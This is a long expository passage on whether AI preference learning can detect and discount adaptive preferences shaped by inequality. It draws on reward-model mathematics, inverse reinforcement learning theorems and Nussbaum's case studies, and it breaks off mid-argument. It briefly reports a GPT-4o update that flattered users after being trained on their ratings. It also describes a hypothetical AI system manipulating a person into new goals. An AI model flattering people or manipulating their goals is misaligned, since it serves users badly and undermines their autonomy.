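# Can preference learning exclude preferences distorted by unequal conditions, and does it need an objective standard of welfare to do so?

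## What preference learning is and why adaptive preferences trouble it

Preference learning fits a model of what people want to their choices, ratings or comparisons, so that an AI system can act on the model. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down in advance. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the need with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who the president is, the question of which poem is better has no right answer, so the developer asks people to choose and trains the system on their choices.

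Developers who work this way mostly take people's preferences as given. But some preferences formed under poverty, discrimination or subordination, and a system that satisfies them may help keep those conditions in place. Economists and philosophers debated such cases long before AI researchers did, usually calling them adaptive preferences. These are preferences that people have adjusted to the options they have, for example by wanting less because little is available.

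### Fitting a score to comparisons

A typical dataset for a language model holds many entries of the same form: a prompt, the answer a person chose, and the answer that person rejected. From these entries developers train a reward model, a function that gives each answer a single score meant to predict which answer people prefer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links the scores to the choices:

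$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{logistic}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the logistic function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95.

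Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

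Lambert points out that only differences in score count, so scores of 102 and 101 yield the same prediction as 2 and 1. A higher score therefore means that people would probably choose that answer over the other, even if both are bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy and denies that it measures anything absolute.

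The formula also has no term for why someone chose an option. One person picks A from enthusiasm, another from haste, and a third because B seems meant for other people, but all three leave the same record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about paid raters, whose labels are influenced by instructions, time pressure and cultural background. Pooling many raters' labels does not remove these influences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the pooled score reflects who the developers sampled and how they combined the answers, and there is no neutral "human preference" for it to recover.

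### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from people's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds good behaviour. The learner records the situations a person faced and the actions they took. The method also requires an assumption about how well people pursue their goals, and the simplest is that they do so perfectly. The learner then searches for a reward function under which the recorded actions would have been the best ones available. Several reward functions will usually fit equally well. If a commuter takes the long road every morning, for example, the reason might be a dislike of tolls or a liking for the view.

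Economists call the preference such a method recovers a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated preference, which is what people say they want. The method's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that people choose competently. If a labourer never asks for higher pay, a learner that treats them as choosing well from a full set of options will conclude that asking was not worth it to them, and it may miss that asking was never a realistic option.

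### What developers train on now

Current assistants are still trained on preferences, but no longer only on preferences. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Teaching Claude why* that when it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training used ordinary human-feedback data from chats. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, still lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and allows for training on chats where users pressed a feedback button. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", and says the later stages of training aim for behaviour in line with a written constitution.

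*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture in OpenAI's reward signals, which assess whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like them. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added, among other changes, a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and to validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after release. The company thinks the ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The episode is a clear case of people liking answers that served them badly, though it does not depend on poverty or subordination.

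Some researchers want to replace the single learned score with written criteria. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a model compare two answers criterion by criterion, under principles that people can inspect and edit. The system averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks, 5.1 points above the strongest conventional open reward model. The paper presents this result as better alignment with human preferences, so it still uses preferences to evaluate the system, even though they no longer supply the score.

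### Sour grapes, deprivation and Vasanti

The social theorist Jon Elster took the standard image of an adaptive preference from the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox wants the grapes, finds that it cannot reach them, and decides that they are sour. As Martha Nussbaum summarises Elster's account in *Women and Human Development* (2000), the change happens through a causal process that the person does not choose, control or notice. Elster distinguishes this from several similar processes. Learning from experience also changes desires, but the change tends to last, whereas someone with an adaptive preference may prefer the city while living there and the country after moving to it. People who deliberately reshape their own character have chosen the change. Wishful thinking changes a person's view of the facts without changing the desire, and manipulation requires someone else who intends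 the change.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have known little but hardship can become reconciled to conditions that others would protest against, so a policy that counts only satisfaction will record little wrong. One of his examples is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Great Bengal Famine, in which 45.6% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Yet widows in India tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. The survey covered reported health, not preferences, and in Nussbaum's account these particular widows were not medically examined, so the contrast relies on the condition of widows in general. Still, such a large gap in the wrong direction is hard to explain if self-reports track circumstances. Unlike the fox, many of the people Sen describes never wanted what they lacked, because they grew up without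 it or had heard from childhood that it was for others.

Nussbaum's best-known case is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she also seems to have thought it was part of a woman's lot, something to put up with because she depended on her husband and had moved into his home. She did not think of the abuse as a violation of her rights. She eventually left and went on to help other battered women report their cases to the police.

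Vasanti wanted the violence to stop all along. Unlike the fox, she had adapted her sense of what she could claim rather than her desire. Nussbaum hesitates over whether "preference" is the right word for putting up with abuse. A second woman, Jayamma, had adapted more deeply. At the brick kiln where she worked, women earned less than men for heavier labour and had no chance of promotion, and Jayamma neither protested nor thought the arrangement wrong. A system that observes only behaviour would not distinguish the two women, since both stay where they are. Asking them would help to some extent, because Vasanti could have said that the beatings were bad, while Jayamma would have reported no complaint about the kiln.

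Adaptation differs from ignorance, addiction and weakness of will, which are more familiar reasons people want or do what is bad for them. An ignorant person lacks a fact and might change course on learning it. Someone with an addiction may crave a drug while wishing to be rid of the craving. A weak-willed person acts against their own judgment, as when a saver spends the rent money and later regrets it. In these cases, we can often appeal to a better-placed attitude of the person's own: the view they would hold if informed, their wish to quit, or their regret. With deep adaptation, that attitude may have adapted too, so Jayamma might have said exactly what she said at the kiln even after thinking it over on a calm morning.

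Adaptive preferences are not always easy to distinguish from preferences that reflect a lack of information. Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and who, before a government programme reached them, did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. This was partly because they lacked information. After the programme, they petitioned the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. Information alone may not explain why they went from knowing that the water was bad to demanding better.

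Adapting to what is possible isn't always bad. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, and Nussbaum gave up a childhood ambition to be the best opera singer in the world. Both changes have the fox-and-grapes structure, but most people would call them healthy. Nussbaum argues against Elster that if the same causal process shapes the preferences of the would-be singer and the serf who never aspires to equality, something else must explain why only the serf's adjustment is regrettable. She thinks this explanation requires an account of what people have a right to, which is one of the answers in dispute.

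### Three theories of well-being

Anyone who calls a preference a poor guide to what is good for a person relies on some idea of what is good for that person. Philosophers usually sort these ideas into three groups.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering. Money, friendship and liberty are good for a person only through the experiences they bring. Because hedonism judges a life by how it feels to the person living it, it has trouble explaining the harm to people who have stopped feeling their deprivation. Nussbaum opens her discussion with a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife writes that, in the squalid women's quarters, it rarely occurred to her that there was pain. A hedonist who believes her must conclude that the squalor harmed her less than her doctor thought. The hedonist can reply that we should compare her life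 with the pleasure a better one would have brought. The case of the Andhra Pradesh women gives this reply some support, but it is awkward for the hedonist because the programme greatly increased their discontent. They were still glad of the improvements and would not have gone back.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Welfare economists who equate well-being with preference satisfaction hold this view, and a system that maximises a reward model is closer to this theory than to the other two. The simplest version counts actual desires, including Jayamma's acceptance of her wage. Most defenders prefer to count informed preferences, meaning what a person would want with full relevant information and sound reasoning. Whether this helps with adaptation depends on how much such information and reasoning would change an adapted preference.

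Objective-list theorists hold that some things, typically including health, knowledge, friendship and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they want them. Sen and Nussbaum use the related idea of a capability, a real opportunity to do or be something valuable, such as being healthy or educated. A theorist of this kind can say that Vasanti's marriage was bad for her, whatever she had come to accept, without guessing what a better-informed Vasanti would have wanted. But somebody has to write the list and defend it to people who disagree. Feminists who criticise women's existing preferences are regularly accused of telling other women what is good for them.

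These theories lie behind three kinds of standard that a learning system could apply. A subjective standard makes a person's good depend on that person's own attitudes, actual or idealised, as desire theories most clearly do. An objective welfare standard follows the list theories. Hedonism is hard to classify because it treats pleasure as good for people whether or not they want it, but pleasure is in their own minds. A relative standard takes its content from a society, a social role or an agreement. Jayamma's wage could be judged very differently under these standards. It was acceptable by her own attitudes at the time, and also by a relative standard based on the kiln's custom. It would have been wrong by a relative standard based on an equal-pay law, or by an objective standard that included fair treatment at work, whether or not such a law existed.

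An objective standard of welfare can still take account of what people want. Nussbaum calls the view that desires are basically irrelevant to what is good "platonism". She rejects both it and the opposite view, "subjective welfarism", which holds that all existing preferences count equally in politics. But she thinks each starts from something worth keeping: subjective welfarism from respect for people's choices, and platonism from concern for justice in a world where power shapes desire.

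### How the problem reached AI research

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gave an early and clear statement of the problem for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel asked what an AI system should align with, and considered instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, a person's objective interests, and moral values. Revealed preferences are practical to use because the data are available and economists have studied the method closely, but Gabriel raised three objections to them. First, people sometimes prefer what harms them, through ignorance, addiction or giving too much weight to the present. Second, people have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. The third objection is adaptation. Citing Sen, Gabriel argued that people may want less because they mistakenly believe it is all they are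 entitled to hope for, so a system responding to their preferences could act on data that are "heavily compromised" and reflect entrenched discrimination.

This argument is about what could happen, and Gabriel examined no dataset to see whether it does. Gabriel also observed that using informed preferences would require developers to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, so the method would no longer be purely empirical. Even then, information and good reasoning may not be enough, because they are compatible with almost any goal, including self-harm. Gabriel saw more promise in objective interests because people disagree relatively little about the core of well-being. But objective interests do not settle how to trade one person's interests against another's, and Gabriel ended up looking for fair principles that people with different moralities could endorse.

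Gabriel objected to learning from behaviour, but developers of chat assistants rely heavily on raters who compare answers. A rater who compares two replies to a woman in Jayamma's position does not live her life, but may share the norms that make her acceptance look sensible, and so prefer the reply that advises patience. Feedback buttons can bring adaptive preferences into training more directly, because the woman rates the advice herself.

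The wider research literature has mostly not questioned the underlying assumption, which Julia Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) describes as the belief that preferences are concrete manifestations of values, so that a machine aligned with preferences is aligned with values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues tried to measure how common this assumption is. They started with four heavily cited papers on training from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. Two annotators checked each paper against a list of thirteen questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences to stand in for values, 9% started from principles, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation, the search for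 whatever scores highest on a single scale.

All four starting papers concern training assistants or agents on human feedback, so a sample of the work that cites them was bound to lean towards preferences. The 82% therefore describes that tradition better than alignment research as a whole. It was also hard to judge whether a paper defines value. Annotators agreed on this 75% of the time, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was only 0.22. They agreed more often on whether a paper relies on preferences or on principles, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47. Even after a generous correction, preferences would still be the usual stand-in for values in this body of work. In addition, 91% of the papers did not name any particular group whose values the system should follow, and researchers who have not said whose preferences their data hold are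 poorly placed to ask what conditions shaped them.

To act on Gabriel's objection, a developer would need a filter, a rule by which the system drops, discounts or corrects some preferences before acting. The filter would target distorted preferences, which unequal social conditions have shaped in a way that, by some standard, disqualifies them as a guide to the person's good. Can the system tell which preferences are distorted? And should the standard for calling them distorted be subjective, relative or objective?

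## Whether choice data alone can show which preferences are distorted

If choices alone could show which preferences are distorted, developers would not need to pick a theory of well-being. They could collect many choices, model the mistakes people make, and have the learner infer what people wanted from what they did. If a distorted preference is a kind of mistake, the learner would correct it along with the others.

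### The case for inference

Most researchers start from noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. On this model people choose better options more often, and the probability of choosing option c is

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

where U(c) is how much the person values c, and β measures how reliably they pick what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Random slips matter less as data accumulate, but systematic mistakes do not wash out. A person who makes the same mistake every day gives the learner more and more evidence for the wrong conclusion.

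Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled two kinds of systematic mistake, false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue whatever is close at hand. In one example, a simulated diner goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation concludes that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café, because giving in to a nearby temptation can explain the doughnuts. When they asked 120 people to explain similar walks through the same neighbourhood, the participants also rated temptation highest. So a learner can reasonably infer a preference that goes against most of someone's choices, and a filter for distorted preferences would have to do the same.

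Mistakes can even help the learner. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality made people's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did. For example, a far-sighted driver might stay in lane whether or not they care about speed, whereas a short-sighted driver who likes speed pulls out to overtake, which reveals the preference. But the learner has to model the mistake roughly correctly. When it treated biased people's errors as random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether.

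Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them from data. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids in search of rewards, and some were short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. A neural network learned how the demonstrators turned goals into actions, and the researchers then used it to infer the goals. They scored each method by how much of the best possible reward a planner could earn by pursuing the inferred goals:

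| What the method assumed | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrators are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The demonstrators are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Biases learned, with the true goals known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Biases learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Biases learned, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The model of human error also doesn't have to be perfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that under certain conditions the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the average error in the human model, where c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around one reward. A more accurate psychological model would then guarantee a tighter limit on the error in the inferred reward. They also showed that small errors in the human model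 can cause large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary picks them, but they think such cases are unlikely in practice.

The same approach could be applied to adaptation. Suppose psychologists established that people low in a hierarchy underestimate, by some measurable amount, their chance of getting a raise if they ask. A learner that corrected for this error would treat Jayamma's silence at the brick kiln as weak evidence about what she wants. Developers would need only a good account of how people misjudge their chances, not a list of objective goods.

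### Why any goal can explain any behaviour

The last row of the table is a warning, and there is a theorem behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a learner can get both the goals and the mistakes out of behaviour. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, meaning a complete account of what the person does in every situation. All of the person's rationality and irrationality goes into the planner. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if

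$$p(R) = \pi$$

The set-up is generous to the learner, which already knows π and the environment perfectly. More observation therefore cannot help.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

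A planner that ignores its input is an absurd model of a person, but more plausible planners also leave a person's preferences ambiguous. Jayamma's silence about her wage could mean that she is content and plans well, or that she wants more pay but habitually defers to others. Asking her does not resolve the ambiguity, because her answers are also behaviour and the theorem applies to them too. She might say "I don't mind the wage" out of contentment, politeness or fear of the foreman.

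Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to show how badly a system could do if it acted on the wrong reward function. The bound concerns regret, which is the difference between the best total reward available and the total that a policy earns. Whatever policy the AI system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

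The factor of one half comes from comparing R with −R. Suppose that under R the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −10, and that no other reward function has a wider gap. A policy that earns 4 under R has a regret of 6. Under −R the same policy earns −4 while the best earns 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to the full gap of 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. Since behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, the learner cannot rule out the worse case. However, the bound covers every conceivable reward function, and nobody thinks they are all equally likely.

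### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. They then point to three degenerate pairs, all compatible with whatever the person does:

- The person wants nothing (R is zero everywhere), and the planner returns π regardless.
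- The person gets 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.

On these accounts Jayamma is indifferent to everything, or gets exactly what she wants at every moment, or defeats herself at every moment.

These three absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be, with description lengths within a small constant of the minimum. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair generates π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Given π, each absurd pair takes only a few more instructions, such as "give 1 for whatever π does".

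Any sensible pair (p, R) can also have both its signs reversed, which gives a person who wants the opposite and acts against that want. The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour, and its description is almost as short. A learner therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether people want health or sickness.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible pair came out shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only "reasonable" languages, meaning ones in which those few extra instructions are short. They also believe that sensible pairs are much longer than the minimum, since a sensible pair has to record, for instance, why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. They support this with examples but leave it as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity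 is not enough to identify a sensible pair, because such a pair could be at most slightly shorter than the absurd ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's conclusion depends on allowing any possible planner. Shah and colleagues raised their result from 2.6% to 86.4% by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions because observing behaviour cannot supply them, and they hope a few simple ones will be enough.

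The theorem rules out a filter built on behaviour alone, but it does not show that the filter needs an objective standard of welfare. The learner needs a normative assumption, which could come from a subjective standard, such as "What people say after calm reflection is closer to what they want", or from an objective one, such as "Nobody is well off when malnourished".

Evidence about how a person's brain reaches decisions might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. A printout of her decision procedure would show which of these explains her call, provided we knew that its variables meant what their names suggest. Nobody has such a printout for a human brain,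 and we would still have to interpret its parts if we did.

In the grid experiments, inference worked once the learner assumed that people are good at getting what they want. That assumption can make distorted preferences harder to detect. A learner that starts from it will tend to infer a goal from a stable, lifelong pattern of acceptance, such as Jayamma's silence. An assumption chosen because it works well for people in general may therefore work worst for the people whose preferences prompted the worry.

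### When the learner misjudges a person's options

Suppose the developer accepts some assumption about planning. Behaviour still leaves a good deal unsettled, as economists have known since the 1990s. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), under noisy rationality the observed choice probabilities π(a|s) in situation s give only differences in value:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

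Q(s, a) is the total value a person expects from taking action a in state s, including everything that follows from it. It combines how much they like the outcomes, how far they discount the future, and what they believe will happen. A worker who turns down a better job may dislike the work, care little about next year's pay, or expect to be harassed there. The researcher cannot tell these explanations apart from choices alone without already knowing two of the three components or restricting them in some way.

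Choices reveal even less about the preferences of people who are still finding out what is possible for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who gradually stops making serious mistakes. In general, the observer can learn only which action the person prefers in each situation, not how they would rank the others. Stronger guarantees are possible if the person is noisily rational while learning, but a real person would have to know the value of every action with unrealistic precision.

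Small errors about a person's circumstances can also matter a great deal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the three standard models of behaviour lose their guarantees if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to. This is compatible with the result of Hong and colleagues, who assume that behaviour picks out a single true reward and bound the average error, whereas Skalse and Abate consider the worst reward function that the data allow. Adaptation is a reason to take the worst case seriously, because an outsider may be badly wrong about what would happen to a worker who complained.

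Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its bright wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper compared it with a cheaper packet infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices. In simulated grids, such errors usually did not change what the robot did. They did the most damage when the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available to the person and also missed options the person did have. At worst, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

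Unequal conditions create this sort of error, as with the labourer who could never realistically ask for higher pay. The labourer's preferences may be undistorted, and the learner's mistake is about which options the workplace offered.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that behaviour may never separate these two possibilities. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with unknown probabilities, and who learns from the results. A biased user registers a real success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, the biased user experiences a success rate of

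$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

An employee's job applications might succeed 80% of the time, but the employee writes off half of those successes as luck. With u = 0.5 and v = 0, the success rate they experience is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. They will act exactly like an employee who perceives outcomes accurately at a firm where applications succeed 40% of the time. The first employee needs encouragement, while the second may be facing discrimination. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of user apart, using 10,000 simulated histories of each kind with up to 800 choices per history. The classifiers were right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

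Experiments can do better than observation. Some biases depend on what the user already believes, as when people explain away evidence against a favourite option. Deliberately making that option fail several times in a row exposes such a bias, because an unbiased user gives up on the option and a biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, exposing the bias took 16 to 27 rounds. The test does not work on every bias, and it would reveal nothing about the employee above, who already registers every failure correctly. It also works only if the user fits one of the assumed models. Biechy and colleagues say that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real people, and that finding a bias is not the same as improving someone's welfare.

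### Two ways to adapt

The discussion so far has assumed that the person has a true goal and asked whether the learner can find it. This assumption fits one model of adaptation, in which the person's goal stays the same but their planning goes wrong. Vasanti's case is close to this model, because she wanted the violence to stop all along. A learner with the right model of her planning could in principle infer her wish for safety from years of apparent acceptance.

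In the other model, the goal itself has changed, as it did for the fox, and the planner may be faultless. A perfect learner with unlimited data would correctly infer that the person wants what they have, so it would have no error to correct. To discount this preference, the developer needs a reason to think that an accurately inferred goal is still a poor guide to the person's good.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a close parallel, an AI system that manipulates a person, by anything from misleading advertisements to brain surgery, until the person pursues a new end. One pair of planner and goal compatible with the person's behaviour is a rational planner with a new goal. Another is the old goal with a planner that the system has overridden. Both pairs predict the same behaviour before and after the manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann prefer the second, based on a prior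 that "captures our intuitions" about what people want. They also note that their definition of overriding has no natural baseline, since a system that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. Unequal conditions raise the same difficulty, because we have to decide which conditions count as leaving a person alone.

An invented example shows how far numbers can take us. In a region where women face unequal conditions, 70% of those offered two posts choose the lower-paid one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this share into a score gap:

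$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 0.847$$

A conventional reward model would store 0.847 as the strength of the preference for the lower-paid post. But suppose the total is the sum of a real preference and a pressure term, which stands for whatever the unequal conditions add. Then any two numbers that add up to 0.847 fit the data equally well:

| Explanation | Preference | Pressure | Total | Predicted share |
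|---|---|---|---|---|
| They simply like the lower-paid post | 0.847 | 0 | 0.847 | 70% |
| They slightly prefer the better-paid post but face pressure to leave it | −0.201 | 1.048 | 0.847 | 70% |
| They strongly like the lower-paid post but face pressure to earn more | 1.500 | −0.653 | 0.847 | 70% |

More women making the same choice would only fix the total more precisely.

Now suppose a comparable group gets the same offer under equal conditions, and 45% choose the lower-paid post. Their score gap is ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.201, so the conditions shift the score by 0.847 − (−0.201) = 1.048. The comparison shows an effect that a difference in noise cannot explain, because changing β stretches or shrinks the gap but never reverses its sign. The estimate requires that the groups be alike in other respects, and ideally that people were assigned to the conditions at random.

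The comparison still does not identify the women whose choices changed, so it cannot show which individual choices a filter should discount. At least 25 in every 100 women must have chosen the lower-paid post because of the unequal conditions, since 70 − 45 = 25. The number could be as high as 55 in 100 if other women would choose that post only under equal conditions. So between 36% and 79% of the women who chose the lower-paid post would have chosen differently under equal conditions.

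The comparison also doesn't show why the choices changed. Some women may have wanted the better-paid post but expected to be unwelcome there, while others may have stopped wanting it. Repeating the offer under equal conditions would provide more evidence but wouldn't settle the question. Women who then switch may have lost a false expectation or adapted again, and those who don't may have a lasting preference or a lasting fear.

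The two percentages don't show which group's preference is the better guide to a woman's good. We could treat the equal group as the standard and call 1.048 the size of the distortion. Someone else could say that the lower-paid post is near family and leaves time for friends, that people in the equal group compete for pay because their neighbours do, and that the equal group's preference is therefore the distorted one, with a distortion of −1.048. Most readers will find the first view more plausible, probably because they think people who face discrimination are badly placed to judge their own lives. That is a reasonable normative assumption, but the percentages would be the same if it were false.

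### Borrowing people's judgement

People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as well, so people who agree must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. A developer could learn these assumptions by asking people which choices look like mistakes. The judgments of the 120 people who saw temptation in the walk to the doughnut shop suggest that this works for familiar lapses.

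Relying on people's agreement is less promising for identifying adapted preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, that people disagree about which answer to a well-known puzzle about risk is rational, and that the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. Even when people agree, their agreement may have the same source as the preference it is supposed to check. Raters may, for example, share the norms that led to Jayamma's acceptance.

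*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more principled assumption, that people make good use of limited time and attention. This limits the mistakes a planner can make, so it may avoid the problem of absurd planners. It also gives more weight to choices people have thought about for longer. The paper describes the assumption's appeal as partly normative. But giving up a wish one cannot fulfil can be an excellent use of limited attention. On this assumption, the fox is using its attention well, and Jayamma's acceptance would count for more if she had thought it over for years.

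Pretrained language models offer another source of shared judgement, since they have absorbed an enormous amount of text in which people criticise and excuse one another. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried this on well-known cognitive biases. A language model estimates the probability D that bias influenced a recorded choice, and the reward model then uses a separate β for each choice:

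$$\beta = \text{logistic}(k(\theta - D))$$

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which a choice starts to lose influence, and k sets how abruptly that influence falls. Horter and colleagues trained models on data in which biased answers were preferred to correct ones three times out of four. The model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training on these data, about 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the adjustable β.

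This is good evidence that a language model can supply a missing assumption, at least when it is right. Results improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, and by at most 1 point for the 4 that it could barely detect. We know how often it was right because these problems have correct answers. In one of them, people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter and colleagues used correct answers to choose k and θ, and used 20 labelled examples of each bias to adjust the language model's estimates. They left out the test cases on stereotyping because they considered these to reflect social bias, not cognitive bias.

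No such set of correct answers exists for distorted preferences. A current language model could probably explain what is troubling about Jayamma's wage, and might do so better than many human raters. But it has also learned from text that praises patience and knowing one's place, and trained reward models have measurable value biases. To check the model's judgments about adaptation, a developer would need labelled examples, and whoever wrote the labels would have to decide which preferences are bad guides to a person's good.

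Choosing how strongly to filter raises the same problem. If a filter counts each choice of the lower-paid post at 0.35 of its normal weight, the 70% share becomes 45%, which matches the group in equal conditions. At 0.1 it becomes 19%, and the system would steer women towards the better-paid post far more strongly than the women in equal conditions would want. A developer who has only the first group's choices cannot tell which weight to use. Even with both groups' choices, the developer can justify 0.35 only by first deciding that the group in equal conditions is the right standard.

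## The view that these preferences should be kept

A developer who cannot justify a weight of 0.35 could use a weight of 1, so that a woman's choice of the lower-paid post counts as much as anyone else's. Several philosophers would approve, because they accept that unequal conditions influence what people want but deny that this alone makes a preference a poor guide to a person's good. If the conditions are bad, they would change them and keep the preference in the data.

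### When adapting is reasonable

The philosopher Donald Bruckner assumes that wanting something normally gives a person some reason to pursue it, although other reasons may outweigh that one. People's preferences generally respond to their past choices and to what they can get. If that were enough to cancel the reason, few preferences would give anyone a reason to act. Bruckner therefore presumes that an adaptive preference is rational unless something else is wrong with it.

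Bruckner judges such a preference by what the person thinks of it now, whereas Elster looks for the fault in how it formed. Suppose a violinist injures a hand, takes up teaching, and comes to prefer it to performing, perhaps without noticing the change. If the violinist thinks it over and is glad to have the preference, Bruckner would count the preference as a reason to go on teaching. If a fox thought over its dislike of grapes and found it ridiculous, the dislike would not give the fox a reason to avoid them.

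Bruckner admits that the question of how much reflection is enough needs more work. Not just any reflection will do, because people can reflect and still endorse preferences that contradict one another. But hardly anyone could pass a test that required full information about every alternative. Jayamma's case could depend on where the standard is set between these two. She might endorse her acceptance of the wage after an evening's thought but reject it after a month at a kiln where women earned the same as men.

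### The least bad option

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most of the famous cases involve no adapted preference. For Baber, someone prefers x to y if they would choose x after due thought and with the relevant information, so people can prefer things they don't long for. A dieter may lose the craving for bread and cheese but would still eat them if they weren't fattening. The fox in the sour grapes fable likewise preferred grapes all along, since it would have jumped for them as soon as they came within reach.

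On this definition a preference is a position in a ranking. Baber reconstructs the two women's rankings like this:

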